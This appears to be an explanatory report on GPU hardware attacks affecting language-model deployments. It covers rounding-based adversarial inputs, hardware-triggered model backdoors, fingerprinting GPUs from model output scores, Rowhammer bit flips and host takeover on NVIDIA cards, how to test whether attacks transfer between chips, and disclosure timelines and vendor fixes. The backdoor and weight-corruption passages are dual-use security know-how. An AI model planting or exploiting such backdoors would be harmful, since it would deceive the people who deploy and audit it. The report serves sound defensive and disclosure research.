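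An attacker can look for such inputs without altering the model. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard attacked small image classifiers that had been checked with a separate program. According to that check, no tiny change to certain images could alter their labels. Jia and Rinard found tiny changes that did, because the program had not correctly accounted for rounding. They examined two ways of running one type of layer on a CPU and three on an NVIDIA GPU, and searched for separate images for each one. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (2025), Möller and colleagues crafted inputs that get different predictions from different backends, the libraries that carry out a model's matrix calculations.

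Because chips from different vendors generally use different backends, Möller and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs in their later work, so that the software would not add differences. They expect that including other vendors would give attackers more to exploit.

### Identifying the GPU from a model's output

The same rounding differences can reveal which GPU a service uses. An attacker could use this to choose the target of a hardware-triggered backdoor, and a customer who pays for a model on an H100 could use it to check that the provider is not using a cheaper GPU.

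In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to produce random words and collect the scores of the most likely tokens. A classifier then looks for patterns in the digits of those scores. It must first learn from outputs collected on each possible GPU, which a customer can usually rent.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on an A100, an A6000 and an L40S, in two number formats and with three versions of the attention kernel, for a total of 18 combinations. The classifier identified the correct combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It was always right in BF16 but only 64% to 74% accurate in FP16, probably because FP16's rounding differences are smaller. In a more realistic test on rented servers with L40 or A40 GPUs, it chose among 16 combinations with 99.1% accuracy.

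These results require the customer to know the model and have a copy of it. When the classifier was tested on language models that were not in its training data, the task was to identify only the number format, not the GPU. Its accuracy was between 23% and 60%, where guessing would give 25%. The method also needs access to the scores, so a service that returns only text would block it. Batch size changes the scores too, so the customer would need separate training data for each common size.

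The classifier cannot distinguish GPUs that produce the same numbers. In tests on image models, it could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, both from the Turing generation. A hardware-triggered backdoor in those models could not have activated on only one of the two cards.

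## How researchers test whether an attack depends on one chip

A hardware-triggered backdoor works on one chip because its author prepared it for that chip. With most other attacks, nobody knows in advance which chips are vulnerable, so researchers have to run the attack to find out. If it works, the card they tested is vulnerable, but if it fails, the chip may be safe or the attack may have been badly tuned for it.

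### Changing one thing at a time

The first step is to run the attack on the new chip without changing it. If it works, it has transferred in the strictest sense. It often fails because most hardware attacks contain numbers measured on the original chip, such as the size of a cache.

The tester then measures those hidden properties on the new chip. For Rowhammer, they include which addresses share a bank and how many rows each bank has. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues recovered this layout on three GPUs. Each bank of the A6000 has about 65,000 rows of 2 KB. The laptop RTX 3080 and the A100 have half as many rows per bank, and the rows are 2 KB on the 3080 and 1 KB on the A100. A list of row addresses from the A6000 would therefore be wrong for both.

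Next, the tester adapts the attack and tries again. If it now works on one card but fails on another, the tester looks for the difference responsible. Two cards can differ in vendor, generation, die, memory, driver and settings at once, so the best comparisons change only one of these.

Testers can easily change the software alone by installing another driver on the same card. When they skip this step, their results are hard to explain. The classifier in *PAGE404* identified language models less accurately on a second company's GH200, but that machine also had a different driver, so the cause could be the hardware or the software.

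Hardware is harder to isolate because testers can't easily swap the memory on a card and keep the rest. They look for products that match in most respects, such as the A5000 and A4000, which are both Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory but use different dies. Möller and colleagues included an even closer match in their pairwise tests of backdoors, an A100 and a partition of an A100.

### Positive controls

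A positive control is a test on something that should give a positive result. For example, someone searching a beach with a metal detector might first pass it over a coin. If the detector doesn't beep, then failing to find metal in the sand doesn't show that none is there.

The simplest control for a hardware attack is to run the same program on a card that is known to be vulnerable. In the LeftoverLocals survey, for example, leaks from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips showed that the method worked, which made the zeros from an NVIDIA card more believable. This control catches mistakes in the program, but it can't show that the program suits the new chip.

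A better control checks each stage of the attack on the new chip, because a failure at any stage gives the same result, no visible flips. A Rowhammer attack has to find the right rows, open them fast enough and get past Target Row Refresh (TRR), the memory's built-in defense. The cells must also be weak enough to flip, and the flips must go unrepaired until the tester looks for them.

Testers can check the early stages of an attack by timing memory requests. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues found that the L4 and A30 merge repeated requests in much the same way as the A4000, A5000 and A6000, so the method that prevents merging should also work on the L4 and A30. The attack flipped no bits on those two cards, so it probably failed at a later stage.

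TRR is much harder to check. The researchers worked out how it behaves on vulnerable cards by taking a bit they had already flipped and recording which patterns could flip it again. Even small changes to a pattern's length could make the flip disappear. This method can't be used on a card that has never shown a flip, which is where testers most need to understand TRR.

Without a control, researchers could have mistaken even the A6000 for a safe card. In *GPUHammer*, the first arrangement of rows produced no bit flips. The second produced none with 8, 12 or 16 rows, one with 20 rows and eight with 24. If the researchers had stopped at 16, they would have hammered a vulnerable card for many hours and reported that it resisted the attack.

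Experienced researchers can also give up on a good idea too early. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu and colleagues tried opening the aggressor row more often and spreading the pattern over two refresh intervals, but concluded that the simpler pattern was best. *GPUThor* later combined the same two ideas over six intervals and reported about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte on the same model of card. Some of the extra requests in the earlier experiment may have merged, as they probably did in *GeForge*, and a timing check would have revealed this.

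### Cards with the same die and different results

The GPU Rowhammer papers report successes and failures in more detail than the papers on any other attack in this field. The table combines the device tests in *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor*. All flip counts come from *GPUThor* and are totals for four banks.

| GPU | Generation and die | Memory | *GPUHammer* method | *GPUThor* method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
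| A6000 | Ampere, GA102 | GDDR6 | 22 flips | 57,247 flips |
| A5000 | Ampere, GA102 | GDDR6 | 658 flips | 94,389 flips |
| A4500 | Ampere, GA102 | GDDR6 | 19 flips | 18,756 flips |
| A4000 | Ampere, GA104 | GDDR6 | 23 flips | 18,192 flips |
| A10 | Ampere, GA102 | GDDR6 | Not reported | None in 1 GB |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | Ampere, GA104 | GDDR6 | None in four banks | None in 1 GB |
| A100 | Ampere, GA100 | HBM2e | None in four banks | Not reported |
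| A30 | Ampere, GA100 | HBM2 | Not reported | None in 1 GB |
| L4, L40, RTX workstation cards | Ada, several dies | GDDR6 (disputed for the RTX 6000) | Not reported | None in 1 GB each |
| RTX 4090 | Ada, AD102 | GDDR6X | Not reported | None in 1 GB |

The first four rows show that Rowhammer can transfer after adaptation. Both hammering methods worked on two different dies once the researchers had measured the addresses on each card. The takeover of GPU memory also transferred. With the published code from *GPUBreach* and the older hammering method, it took about 7 minutes on the A5000, 4 hours on the A4500 and 7 hours on the A4000, all less than on the A6000. With the new method, it took about a minute on each card.

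In the next two rows, the A10 has the same die as the A6000, and the laptop RTX 3080 has the same die as the A4000. All four are Ampere cards with GDDR6, but the A6000 and A4000 are vulnerable, while the A10 and the laptop card showed no flips. The generation, die and type of memory therefore don't predict the result. *GPUThor* says in its main text that the attack works on all the GDDR6 cards the researchers tested from this family of dies, but it names only the four vulnerable ones. The A10 and the laptop card are exceptions that appear in an appendix.

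The memory chips are a more likely cause. TRR is part of the memory chip, so cards with the same GPU die can have different defenses if their memory comes from different manufacturers or production runs. The A6000 in *GPUThor* had Samsung memory, but the researchers couldn't identify the manufacturer on their rented cards, so they couldn't test this explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing several A10s whose memory they can identify.

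The memory manufacturer's name alone is not enough to predict whether an attack will work. All the A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested had Samsung memory, as did eight RTX 6000 cards from the Ada generation. Their attack worked on all but one of the A6000s and on none of the Ada cards.

### Weighing the explanations

*GPUHammer* suggests that the laptop RTX 3080's memory may be harder to disturb. This was a reasonable explanation in 2025, but *GPUThor* makes it less likely. On the A6000, the newer attack opened a row seven to nine times as often as needed to flip the weakest bits on the vulnerable cards. If the attack came anywhere near that rate on the laptop card, the memory would have to be exceptionally strong to resist it. It seems more likely that the laptop card has a different version of TRR.

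The laptop card also doesn't show that gaming hardware is safe, since Wan and colleagues flipped bits on the RTX 3060.

*GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which Rowhammer flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 row openings. The attack may have failed on the A100 simply because it opened each row too few times. On the A6000, the 24-row pattern opened each row only about 16,000 times per refresh period. At a similar rate, it would not have flipped bits in the HBM2 from those tests, even without TRR. But the A100 uses the newer HBM2e, whose threshold and refresh timing may differ. *GPUThor* hammered the A30's HBM2 with a much stronger pattern, so TRR is a better explanation there.

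*GPUThor* again suggests that the Ada cards have a different TRR. It adds that some cards with GDDR6X may use Refresh Management, the defense that counts openings for a whole bank. That could explain the result on the RTX 4090, but probably not those on the L4 or L40, which have ordinary GDDR6. Hu and colleagues say that the RTX 6000 Ada has GDDR6X and that this may account for their result, but *GPUThor* appears to count it among the GDDR6 cards.

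Two research groups, using different methods, have failed to flip bits on Ada cards. This is reasonable evidence that the published attacks don't work on those cards, but weaker evidence that future attacks won't, since both groups developed their methods on Ampere cards.

Error correction (ECC) could also explain why a test finds no flips. *GPUHammer* notes that the A100's memory can repair single flips inside the chip, before any program reads the data. The appendix to *GPUThor* doesn't report whether ECC was on for the A10, L4 and other cards where no flips were found. If it was, a program that only compared the data before and after hammering would have missed every flip that ECC repaired.

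Very high flip rates would still have been visible, because some flips would have landed in the same small block, where the code could not correct them. Judging by the pairs that *GPUThor* found on the A6000, a card would need roughly 19,000 flips per gigabyte before a tester could expect three pairs in 1 GB. A similar code could therefore hide thousands of flips. The tester can rule this out by checking the GPU's count of repaired errors.

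### What zero flips can rule out

A tester who finds no flips can calculate how surprising that would be on a vulnerable card. If flips occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and

chance of no flips = e^(−expected number of flips)

where e is about 2.718. A tester who hammers 1 GB of a card as vulnerable as the A6000 in the original *GPUHammer* experiment should expect 16 flips. The chance of finding none is e⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 9 million, so a clean result rules out that rate for that pattern.

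The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. If the expected number of flips is 3, the chance of finding none is about 5%. Finding no flips in 1 GB therefore rules out rates above about 3 per gigabyte with 95% confidence. Smaller tests rule out much less, and we can calculate how much from the row sizes in *GPUHammer*.

| Test with no flips | Memory hammered | Flips expected at 16 per GB | Chance of finding none | Highest rate still plausible |
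|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, *GPUHammer* | 0.125 GB | 2 | 14% | 24 per GB |
| Laptop RTX 3080, *GPUHammer* | 0.25 GB | 4 | 2% | 12 per GB |
| Each card in the *GPUThor* appendix | 1 GB | 16 | 0.00001% | 3 per GB |

The researchers hammered four banks on both the A100 and the A6000, but the A100's banks are only a quarter the size of the A6000's. An A100 as vulnerable as the A6000 would have had about a one in seven chance of showing no flips. The *GPUHammer* result is therefore weak evidence that the A100 resists even the hammering pattern the researchers used.

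The tests in *GPUThor* are much stronger. Its method produced at least 72,000 flips per gigabyte on vulnerable cards, so a card with none in 1 GB clearly responds differently. But a small risk remains. If a 24 GB A10 had 3 flips per gigabyte, it would have 72 in total. If 9% of those suited an attack on page tables, as in *GDDRHammer*, an attacker would have about six usable flips.

These limits don't apply to a different pattern. On the same A6000, the method in *GPUThor* found 2,600 times as many flips as the older method. If TRR catches every pattern a tester tries, hammering more memory with those patterns will only confirm that they fail.

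Real flips are also less regular than the formula assumes. In one experiment in *GPUThor*, the older method found 84 flips in four banks of an A5000, and in another it found 658. The experiments may have differed in length or in the banks the researchers chose. When weak cells cluster in some parts of the memory, a small sample is more likely to miss them than the formula predicts.

### How many cards are enough

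Hammering more of one card's memory reveals little about other cards of the same model. One of the 17 A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested showed no flips, and a laboratory that owned only that card might have concluded that the A6000 was safe. Someone who picks one of these 17 cards at random has about a 6% chance of making this mistake, not 1 in 9 million, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between cards.

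Suppose that a share *p* of all cards of a model is vulnerable, and that a tester picks *n* of them at random. The chance that none of the *n* is vulnerable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible after *n* clean results:

upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cards tested, none vulnerable | Share that could still be vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
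| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

With three cards, for example, the limit is 63%, because if 63% of cards were vulnerable, the chance of picking three safe ones in a row would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. Hu and colleagues tested eight Ada cards, so almost a third of cards of that model could still be vulnerable to their attack. A tester would need 59 safe cards in a row to bring the limit down to 5%.

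Positive results are far more informative than negative ones. A single vulnerable card proves that the flaw exists in that GPU model. If 16 of 17 tested A6000s are vulnerable, we can also infer with 95% confidence that at least three quarters of all A6000s are.

These figures assume that the tester picks cards at random, which rarely happens. Cards from one cloud company or one university order may contain memory from the same production run, so testing ten of them may reveal little more than testing one.

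How vulnerable a card appears also depends on the attack. Hu and colleagues compared their method with the older one on all 16 vulnerable cards. One card had 22 bit flips per gigabyte with the older method, among the lowest in the group, but 1,859 with theirs, the third highest. A company that used the older method to choose its safest cards could have picked one that is among the most vulnerable to the newer method.

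### Why good tests are rare

Most hardware attacks on language models have been tested on only one or two types of GPU, because large GPUs are expensive and hammering takes a long time. *GPUThor* spent 24 hours on each bank. At that pace, hammering all 384 banks of one A6000 in turn would take more than a year. Hammering several banks at once is faster, but researchers still usually test only a small part of each card.

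Renting gives researchers access to more GPU models but less control over them. For example, researchers have defeated ECC on only one card, an A6000, because they couldn't turn ECC on in the cards they rented. Hu and colleagues fixed the clock speeds of their own card to keep its timing steady, which cloud customers may not be able to do. Tests that can crash a card or use up its spare rows are also unsafe on rented hardware.

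Failures are harder to diagnose because memory layouts and TRR are undocumented. For some kinds of memory, researchers can use programmable boards that control the chips directly. If bits flip on such a board with the memory's defenses disabled, but not on a GPU, the defenses probably protect the memory on the GPU. If no bits flip on the board either, the cells themselves are probably resistant. This test would be a good positive control, but Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no open equipment of this kind existed for GDDR6, HBM2e or HBM3.

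Failed attacks are also less likely to be published. If ten laboratories each tried an attack on a different GPU and only the two that succeeded published, readers would see two successes in two attempts. The Rowhammer researchers did report failures, but *GPUThor* covers all the additional cards without flips in one short appendix. It doesn't give the number of cards of each model or how long the researchers hammered them.

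According to *GPUBreach*, a security notice from NVIDIA suggests that Rowhammer may affect the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations, but all the published bit flips on NVIDIA cards come from Ampere. NVIDIA may have unpublished results for the other generations, or it may be cautious.

Researchers could make reports of failed attacks more useful without new equipment. They could state how many cards they tested, how much memory they hammered on each and for how long. They could also list the driver, the ECC setting and the memory manufacturer, and say which stages of the attack they checked. Another laboratory could then repeat the test or continue from the stage that failed.

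### What researchers have tested so far

The table covers the main attacks from the earlier sections and the three senses of transfer. "Untested" means the researchers did not report trying it. The column for unchanged attacks has few results, partly because researchers usually adapt an attack before running it on a new chip and don't record whether the original would have worked.

| Attack | Works unchanged on another chip | Works after adaptation | Same kind of flaw elsewhere |
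|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover local memory | Untested for the attack on a language model | Simple test worked on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips; attack on a language model untested beyond one AMD card | Found in chips from four vendors |
| Leftover registers | Untested | Covert channel worked on Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm chips; attack on GPT-2 untested beyond one NVIDIA card | Found in chips from three vendors |
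| Tracking a model's experts through counters or the TLB | Untested | Untested on a second GPU | Related attack worked on a CPU |
| Timing a model under time-slicing | Untested | Untested on a second GPU | Earlier attack recovered the design of a neural network |
| NVLink traffic | Untested | Worked on P100 and V100; language models untested | Untested on other vendors' links |
| Leaks between MIG partitions | Untested on another type of GPU; less accurate on a second GH200 | Untested on another type of GPU | Several shared parts of NVIDIA GPUs leak |
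| Cache shared by a CPU and GPU | Untested beyond the M1 | Untested; researchers expect it to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 | Untested on Intel and AMD chips |
| Token lookup on the CPU | Untested as a separate question | Worked on three Intel CPUs | Untested for lookups on a graphics card |
| Power readings | Untested | Informative on two NVIDIA GPUs; main tests on the A40 only | Power also leaked data from a programmable chip |
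| Rowhammer | Shown only between A6000s | Worked on A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and RTX 3060; failed on A10, A30, A100, laptop RTX 3080 and Ada cards | Found in CPU memory and, on laboratory equipment, in HBM2 |
| Takeover through page tables | Untested | Worked on A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 with ECC off; untested beyond the A6000 with ECC on | Earlier attacks changed CPU page tables |
| Flips in a model's weights | Sensitive positions stay the same for the same model and number format | Real GPU flips tested only on the A6000, with image classifiers | Flips in CPU memory have also damaged neural networks |
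| Hardware-triggered backdoor | Attacker can make it fail on other chips | Worked on nearly all pairs of five NVIDIA devices; language models untested | Untested on other vendors' GPUs |

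## Disclosure, embargoes and fixes

Researchers who find a flaw in a GPU usually tell the manufacturer before they tell the public. NVIDIA knew about the first Rowhammer attack on one of its cards for almost six months before it warned customers. AMD had no fix for the LeftoverLocals flaw when it became public in January 2024, and some AMD cards still lacked one in July 2025.

### From private report to public code

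In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a vulnerability privately to the vendor, and the two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which the researchers keep the finding secret while the vendor confirms it and prepares a response. When the embargo ends, the vendor publishes a security notice and the researchers publish their paper. The researchers may keep the attack code private for longer, because rebuilding the attack from the paper alone takes skill and time.

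| Finding | Private report | First public notice or report | Days between | Attack code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | September 8, 2023 | January 16, 2024 | 130 | Released the same day |
| *GPUHammer* | January 15, 2025 | July 9, 2025 | 175 | Under embargo until August 12, 2025 |
| *GPUBreach* | November 11, 2025 | Early April 2026 | About 145 | Planned for April 13, 2026 |
| *GPUThor* | April 29, 2026 | August 21, 2026 | 114 | Planned for November 15, 2026 |

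Researchers gain little money by waiting to publish. NVIDIA's disclosure program sets rules for participants but doesn't pay them. Google paid the *GPUBreach* team $600, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. Academic researchers also have conference dates to meet. The embargo on the *GPUHammer* code ended in the month of the conference where the paper appeared, and the *GPUThor* code is due on the first day of the conference where Lin and colleagues will present the paper. The conference calendar may therefore have influenced these dates as much as the time NVIDIA needed did.

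### LeftoverLocals: seven vendors, one date

Sorensen discovered LeftoverLocals while working with Trail of Bits, a security company. The flaw could affect any GPU vendor, so the company reported it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes such reports to the vendors concerned. Sorensen and Khlaaf published a timeline that begins with this report and doesn't give the date of the discovery.

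| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8, 2023 | Trail of Bits reports the flaw to CERT/CC |
| September 11 | CERT/CC starts contacting vendors and sets December 11 as the provisional publication date |
| September 14 and 15 | AMD and Qualcomm acknowledge the report |
| September 22 | Khronos, the industry group behind Vulkan and OpenCL, receives the report |
| September 29 | NVIDIA replies that its devices are not affected |
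| November 22 | Trail of Bits moves publication to January 16 because vendors want more time |
| December | Imagination releases a fix to its customers |
| January 11, 2024 | Trail of Bits learns that Qualcomm has patched some of its devices |
| January 13 | Apple replies for the first time and says its A17 and M3 chips contain fixes |
| January 14 | Google tells Trail of Bits that some Imagination GPUs leak |
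| January 16 | Trail of Bits publishes the flaw and AMD publishes its first bulletin |

Without the extra 36 days, the public would have learned of the flaw before Google was ready to release its ChromeOS updates for devices with AMD and Qualcomm GPUs, which it scheduled for January 16. Qualcomm's patch might also have come after the disclosure, though the timeline shows only when Trail of Bits heard about the patch.

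Apple did not respond to the report for four months, though it had fixed the flaw in its new chips and apparently in an older iPad. Owners of the M2 MacBook Air had no fix when they learned of the flaw.

The people running the disclosure did not hear about the leaks on Imagination GPUs until two days before publication, when Imagination had already released its fix.

### AMD's eighteen months of updates

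AMD acknowledged the report within a week, but when the embargo ended it was still investigating what to do. According to AMD's bulletin, the first driver updates came in May 2024, almost four months after publication. They added AMD's optional operating mode for preventing the leak.

AMD revised the bulletin 11 times in 18 months. In August 2024, it removed the Ryzen 3000 processors with built-in graphics because they were not affected, and added two other groups of processors. In November, it changed the planned driver version from 24 to 25, which suggests the update was delayed until the next year. The MI210, a data-center GPU, received its fix for leaks between virtual machines in June 2025.

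AMD released the Windows update for the Radeon RX 7900 XT, the GPU on which the researchers had spied on a language model, on June 5, 2025. This was 21 months after the private report and almost 17 months after publication. When AMD last revised the bulletin, in July 2025, it still hadn't released Windows updates for the other two AMD devices in the original tests, the RX 6700 XT and the Ryzen 7 5700G. It was aiming to release them in October.

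The update does not stop the leak until an administrator turns on the new mode, so a card with up-to-date drivers may still leak if its owner has not read the release notes.

### Three Rowhammer reports to NVIDIA

Lin and colleagues reported *GPUHammer* to NVIDIA on January 15, 2025, and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud customers might be at risk. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and asked the researchers to withhold the code until August 12. NVIDIA was still looking for a fix when they wrote the paper.

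NVIDIA instead advised customers to turn on error correction (ECC), a setting that already existed. In its *Security Notice* (2025), the company describes Rowhammer as a problem of the whole memory industry and says it is responding to customers' questions. Nussbacher's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025) quotes a news report that dates the notice to July 9. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that the notice explains how to check the ECC setting, and that Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chip turn it on automatically. The *GPUHammer* code has since become public, according to Lin and colleagues' website.

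The same group reported *GPUBreach* to NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft on November 11, 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its July notice. The attack became public in early April 2026, and BleepingComputer reported that the paper and code would follow on April 13. In June, University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* still described the update as a possibility. It also reported that the researchers had confirmed the underlying driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions.

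The report on *GPUThor* followed on April 29, 2026. NVIDIA asked for an embargo until August 25, when it planned to publish a notice. The notice came out four days early, on August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The researchers published their paper on August 25. As of early October, they planned to release the code on November 15.

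NVIDIA's advice in August was broader than in 2025. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) summarizes it for research centers that pool their computers. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. It also suggests using data-center products where security matters most. To follow that suggestion, anyone with workstation cards would have to buy new hardware.

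NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host computer. The researchers also gained root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on, so "limit" is more accurate than "block".

Neither the *GPUHammer* nor the *GPUThor* paper names a memory manufacturer among the companies the researchers notified, although TRR, the defense that failed, is built into the memory chips. NVIDIA may have passed the reports on, but a private report sent only to the GPU vendor may not reach the engineers who could change the memory.

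### Which flaws get a CVE number

LeftoverLocals is listed as CVE-2023-4969 in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. Administrators use CVE identifiers to find out which product versions a flaw affects and check whether they have installed the fix. AMD rated LeftoverLocals as medium severity.

*GPUThor* had no CVE when OSG published its guidance in August, and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported the same in September. The public accounts of *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach* don't give one either. OSG notes that Rowhammer is a general class of memory attack, not one specific to NVIDIA. A CVE entry is most useful when there are both faulty and repaired versions to list, and the A6000 has no repaired version.

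This reasoning doesn't explain the missing number for *GPUBreach*, which also used flaws in NVIDIA's driver. NVIDIA regularly fixes driver flaws. For example, the security company Quarkslab found two flaws in how the driver handles memory, and NVIDIA fixed them in its October 2025 update. None of the accounts of *GPUBreach* reports a similar fix.

NVIDIA has also assigned CVEs to information leaks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's virtual GPU software that let one virtual machine read measurements of the whole GPU, which other customers' work could influence. But NVIDIA told the *PAGE404* researchers that their leak between MIG partitions was not a security issue, partly because it was coarse, though whole-GPU measurements are coarse too. One difference is that a software change can hide whole-GPU measurements, while giving each MIG partition its own counters would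 take new hardware. If that difference explains NVIDIA's decisions, the CVE catalogue is least likely to include the flaws that are hardest to fix.

### Patch, setting, advice or redesign

News reports often say that a vendor has "addressed" a flaw, which can refer to several kinds of response. A patch changes the faulty software, so the owner only has to install it. A new or existing setting protects the owner only after someone turns it on, and advice helps only after the owner follows it. A redesign protects people who buy the next product.

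| Case | Vendor's response | Kind of remedy | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals, Qualcomm | New firmware for some devices | Patch | Install the update when the device maker offers it |
| LeftoverLocals, Imagination | New driver package | Patch | Install the update when the device maker offers it |
| LeftoverLocals, Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3; at least one older device apparently repaired | New products and a patch | Update the software or buy a newer device |
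| LeftoverLocals, AMD | New operating mode, off by default | Setting delivered in an update | Install the driver and turn on the mode |
| *GPUHammer* | Recommendation to use ECC | Advice about an existing setting | Turn on ECC and accept its costs |
| *GPUBreach* | No new remedy announced by June 2026 | None beyond the earlier advice | Turn on ECC if the card has it |
| *GPUThor* | Recommendation to use ECC, the IOMMU and monitoring | Advice; a complete fix needs a redesign | Change the settings and keep untrusted programs off the GPU |

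Only the patches protect owners who have never heard of the flaw. Owners of gaming cards without ECC can't follow NVIDIA's first recommendation, which is to enable ECC, and BleepingComputer reports that the researchers consider such cards completely unprotected against *GPUBreach*.

NVIDIA could patch the driver flaws described in *GPUBreach*, but Lin and colleagues also want it to reconsider how far the driver trusts data that the GPU can write. Such a redesign would take longer than fixing individual bugs, but it would not require new chips.

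### Why the fixes are slow

When one flaw affects many vendors, they rarely have fixes ready at the same time. Seven GPU vendors received the LeftoverLocals report, and software companies such as Google and Microsoft later joined the group. By January 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had patched only some devices, and AMD had not released one. Any publication date therefore leaves some vendors' customers without a fix or makes other customers wait for a warning.

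A finished fix may also have to pass through several companies. Imagination licenses its GPU designs to chip makers, so its December fix still had to reach phone makers and then phone owners. Qualcomm told users to install updates "as they become available from their device makers". AMD refers some Linux users to the supplier of their Linux distribution. Google could act faster on ChromeOS because it distributes the operating system itself.

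Rowhammer is harder to fix because the weakness is in the memory cells. The memory is soldered to the graphics card, so an owner would have to replace the whole card. OSG warns that a driver update alone cannot fully solve the problem. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the GDDR6 standard already includes a stronger defense, Refresh Management, but it only works if manufacturers build it into their products and turn it on.

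The remaining obstacle is that these protections reduce performance. AMD's new mode would most slow shared machines, which also need protection most. ECC uses memory and slows cards even if they never run a stranger's program. Vendors therefore have a reason to leave such protections off by default. A company that rents out shares of a GPU has less justification for leaving them off, since its customers bear the risk and usually can't change the setting.

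### Should researchers wait?

Supporters of long embargoes argue that vendors and their customers need time to act before attackers learn about a flaw. The president of Khronos praised months of private work that made sure companies were "aware and able to act". Qualcomm commended the LeftoverLocals researchers for coordinating their disclosure. The argument for long embargoes is particularly strong when an amateur can carry out the attack with a short program, as with LeftoverLocals.

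People who want earlier publication reply that users can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about, and that a vendor with no deadline has little reason to hurry. HackingPassion, a personal blog, criticized the wait of almost five months between the *GPUBreach* report and its publication, mocked the $600 bounty, and noted that NVIDIA still had no patch for the driver flaws. An administrator who had known earlier could have stopped sharing GPUs between strangers without waiting for any vendor.

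LeftoverLocals mostly supports the argument for waiting. Vendors used the embargo to prepare patches, and the extension let Google release its updates on the day of publication. But if Trail of Bits had waited until AMD had updated every card, it would have stayed silent for more than two years. During that time, owners of vulnerable MacBooks and companies running language models on AMD cards would have had no warning.

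The embargo on *GPUHammer* is harder to defend. ECC was already available on the A6000 when NVIDIA received the report, so customers could have turned it on in January 2025 instead of July. NVIDIA needed some time to repeat the experiment and check its other products, but it was not building a patch for customers during those six months.

For 114 days during the embargo on *GPUThor*, NVIDIA's public notice still recommended ECC against Rowhammer, although the researchers had told the company they could defeat it. ECC did make an attack much slower, and few people outside the research group could have carried one out. But a cloud company that trusted the notice might have thought ECC alone made it safe to share cards between strangers. As soon as it confirmed the report, NVIDIA could have recommended adding the IOMMU and watching for errors, without explaining how the attack worked.

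Among Rowhammer attacks, *GPUBreach* should have been the best case for an embargo, because NVIDIA had driver flaws to patch. The researchers published after five months, apparently without a patch. The embargo also provided less secrecy than it seemed to, because it bound only the people who had agreed to it, and anyone else who had read the *GPUHammer* paper was free to try the next step. Schneier reports that two other teams independently demonstrated attacks that gave them control of the host computer, both on the same day. Like *GPUBreach*, both attacks changed page tables, so at least three groups were probably working on similar ideas during the embargo.

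There is little evidence that publication has led to real attacks. Sims reported that nobody had seen Rowhammer used outside research. That is somewhat reassuring about publishing Rowhammer papers, although few victims of a brief memory error would think to look for an attacker. For LeftoverLocals, the absence of known attacks is not reassuring, because GPUs keep no record of reads from local memory.

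The disagreement shrinks if researchers treat the warning, the paper and the code separately. If the vendor can patch the flaw, a fixed embargo of a few months gives it a fair chance to do so, and one late vendor should not delay everyone else's warning. If the only immediate remedy is a setting customers already have, the vendor should recommend that setting as soon as it confirms the flaw, and the researchers can still withhold the details.

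The Next Web argues that the time until criminals have a working attack is usually counted from the release of the code, not the paper. However, outside researchers also use the code to find out which other cards are vulnerable. On their website, Lin and colleagues encourage others to extend their program to more models, and Hu's group used the *GPUHammer* code in its comparison of A6000 cards. The *GPUThor* code is planned for release 82 days after the paper, which gives owners time to change their settings and lets other laboratories check the result.

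### What a list of affected models leaves out

The OSG guidance lists four cards on which researchers flipped bits: the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It also mentions two cards that OSG members have used, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti. Both have the same type of memory as those four, but NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable.

An administrator reading this can't tell that the evidence for the two cards is different. Lin and colleagues hammered an A10 without success, but they did not test the RTX 2080 Ti. OSG sensibly tells its members to prioritize all shared systems with GDDR6 cards, whether or not the card is on the list.

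NVIDIA's general warning doesn't help owners much either. Its 2025 notice, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), says the risk depends on the memory chip, the platform, the design and the settings. OSG's guidance repeats that sentence 13 months later. The warning is accurate, but owners can change only the settings, and most don't know which company made their card's memory.

A list also needs to include what researchers did on each card. The Next Web claims that *GPUThor* gains root access on all four models with ECC on, while The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) correctly limits that result to the A6000. Sims made a similar mistake when he described *GDDRHammer* as a danger to Ada cards, on which Hu's group had flipped no bits.

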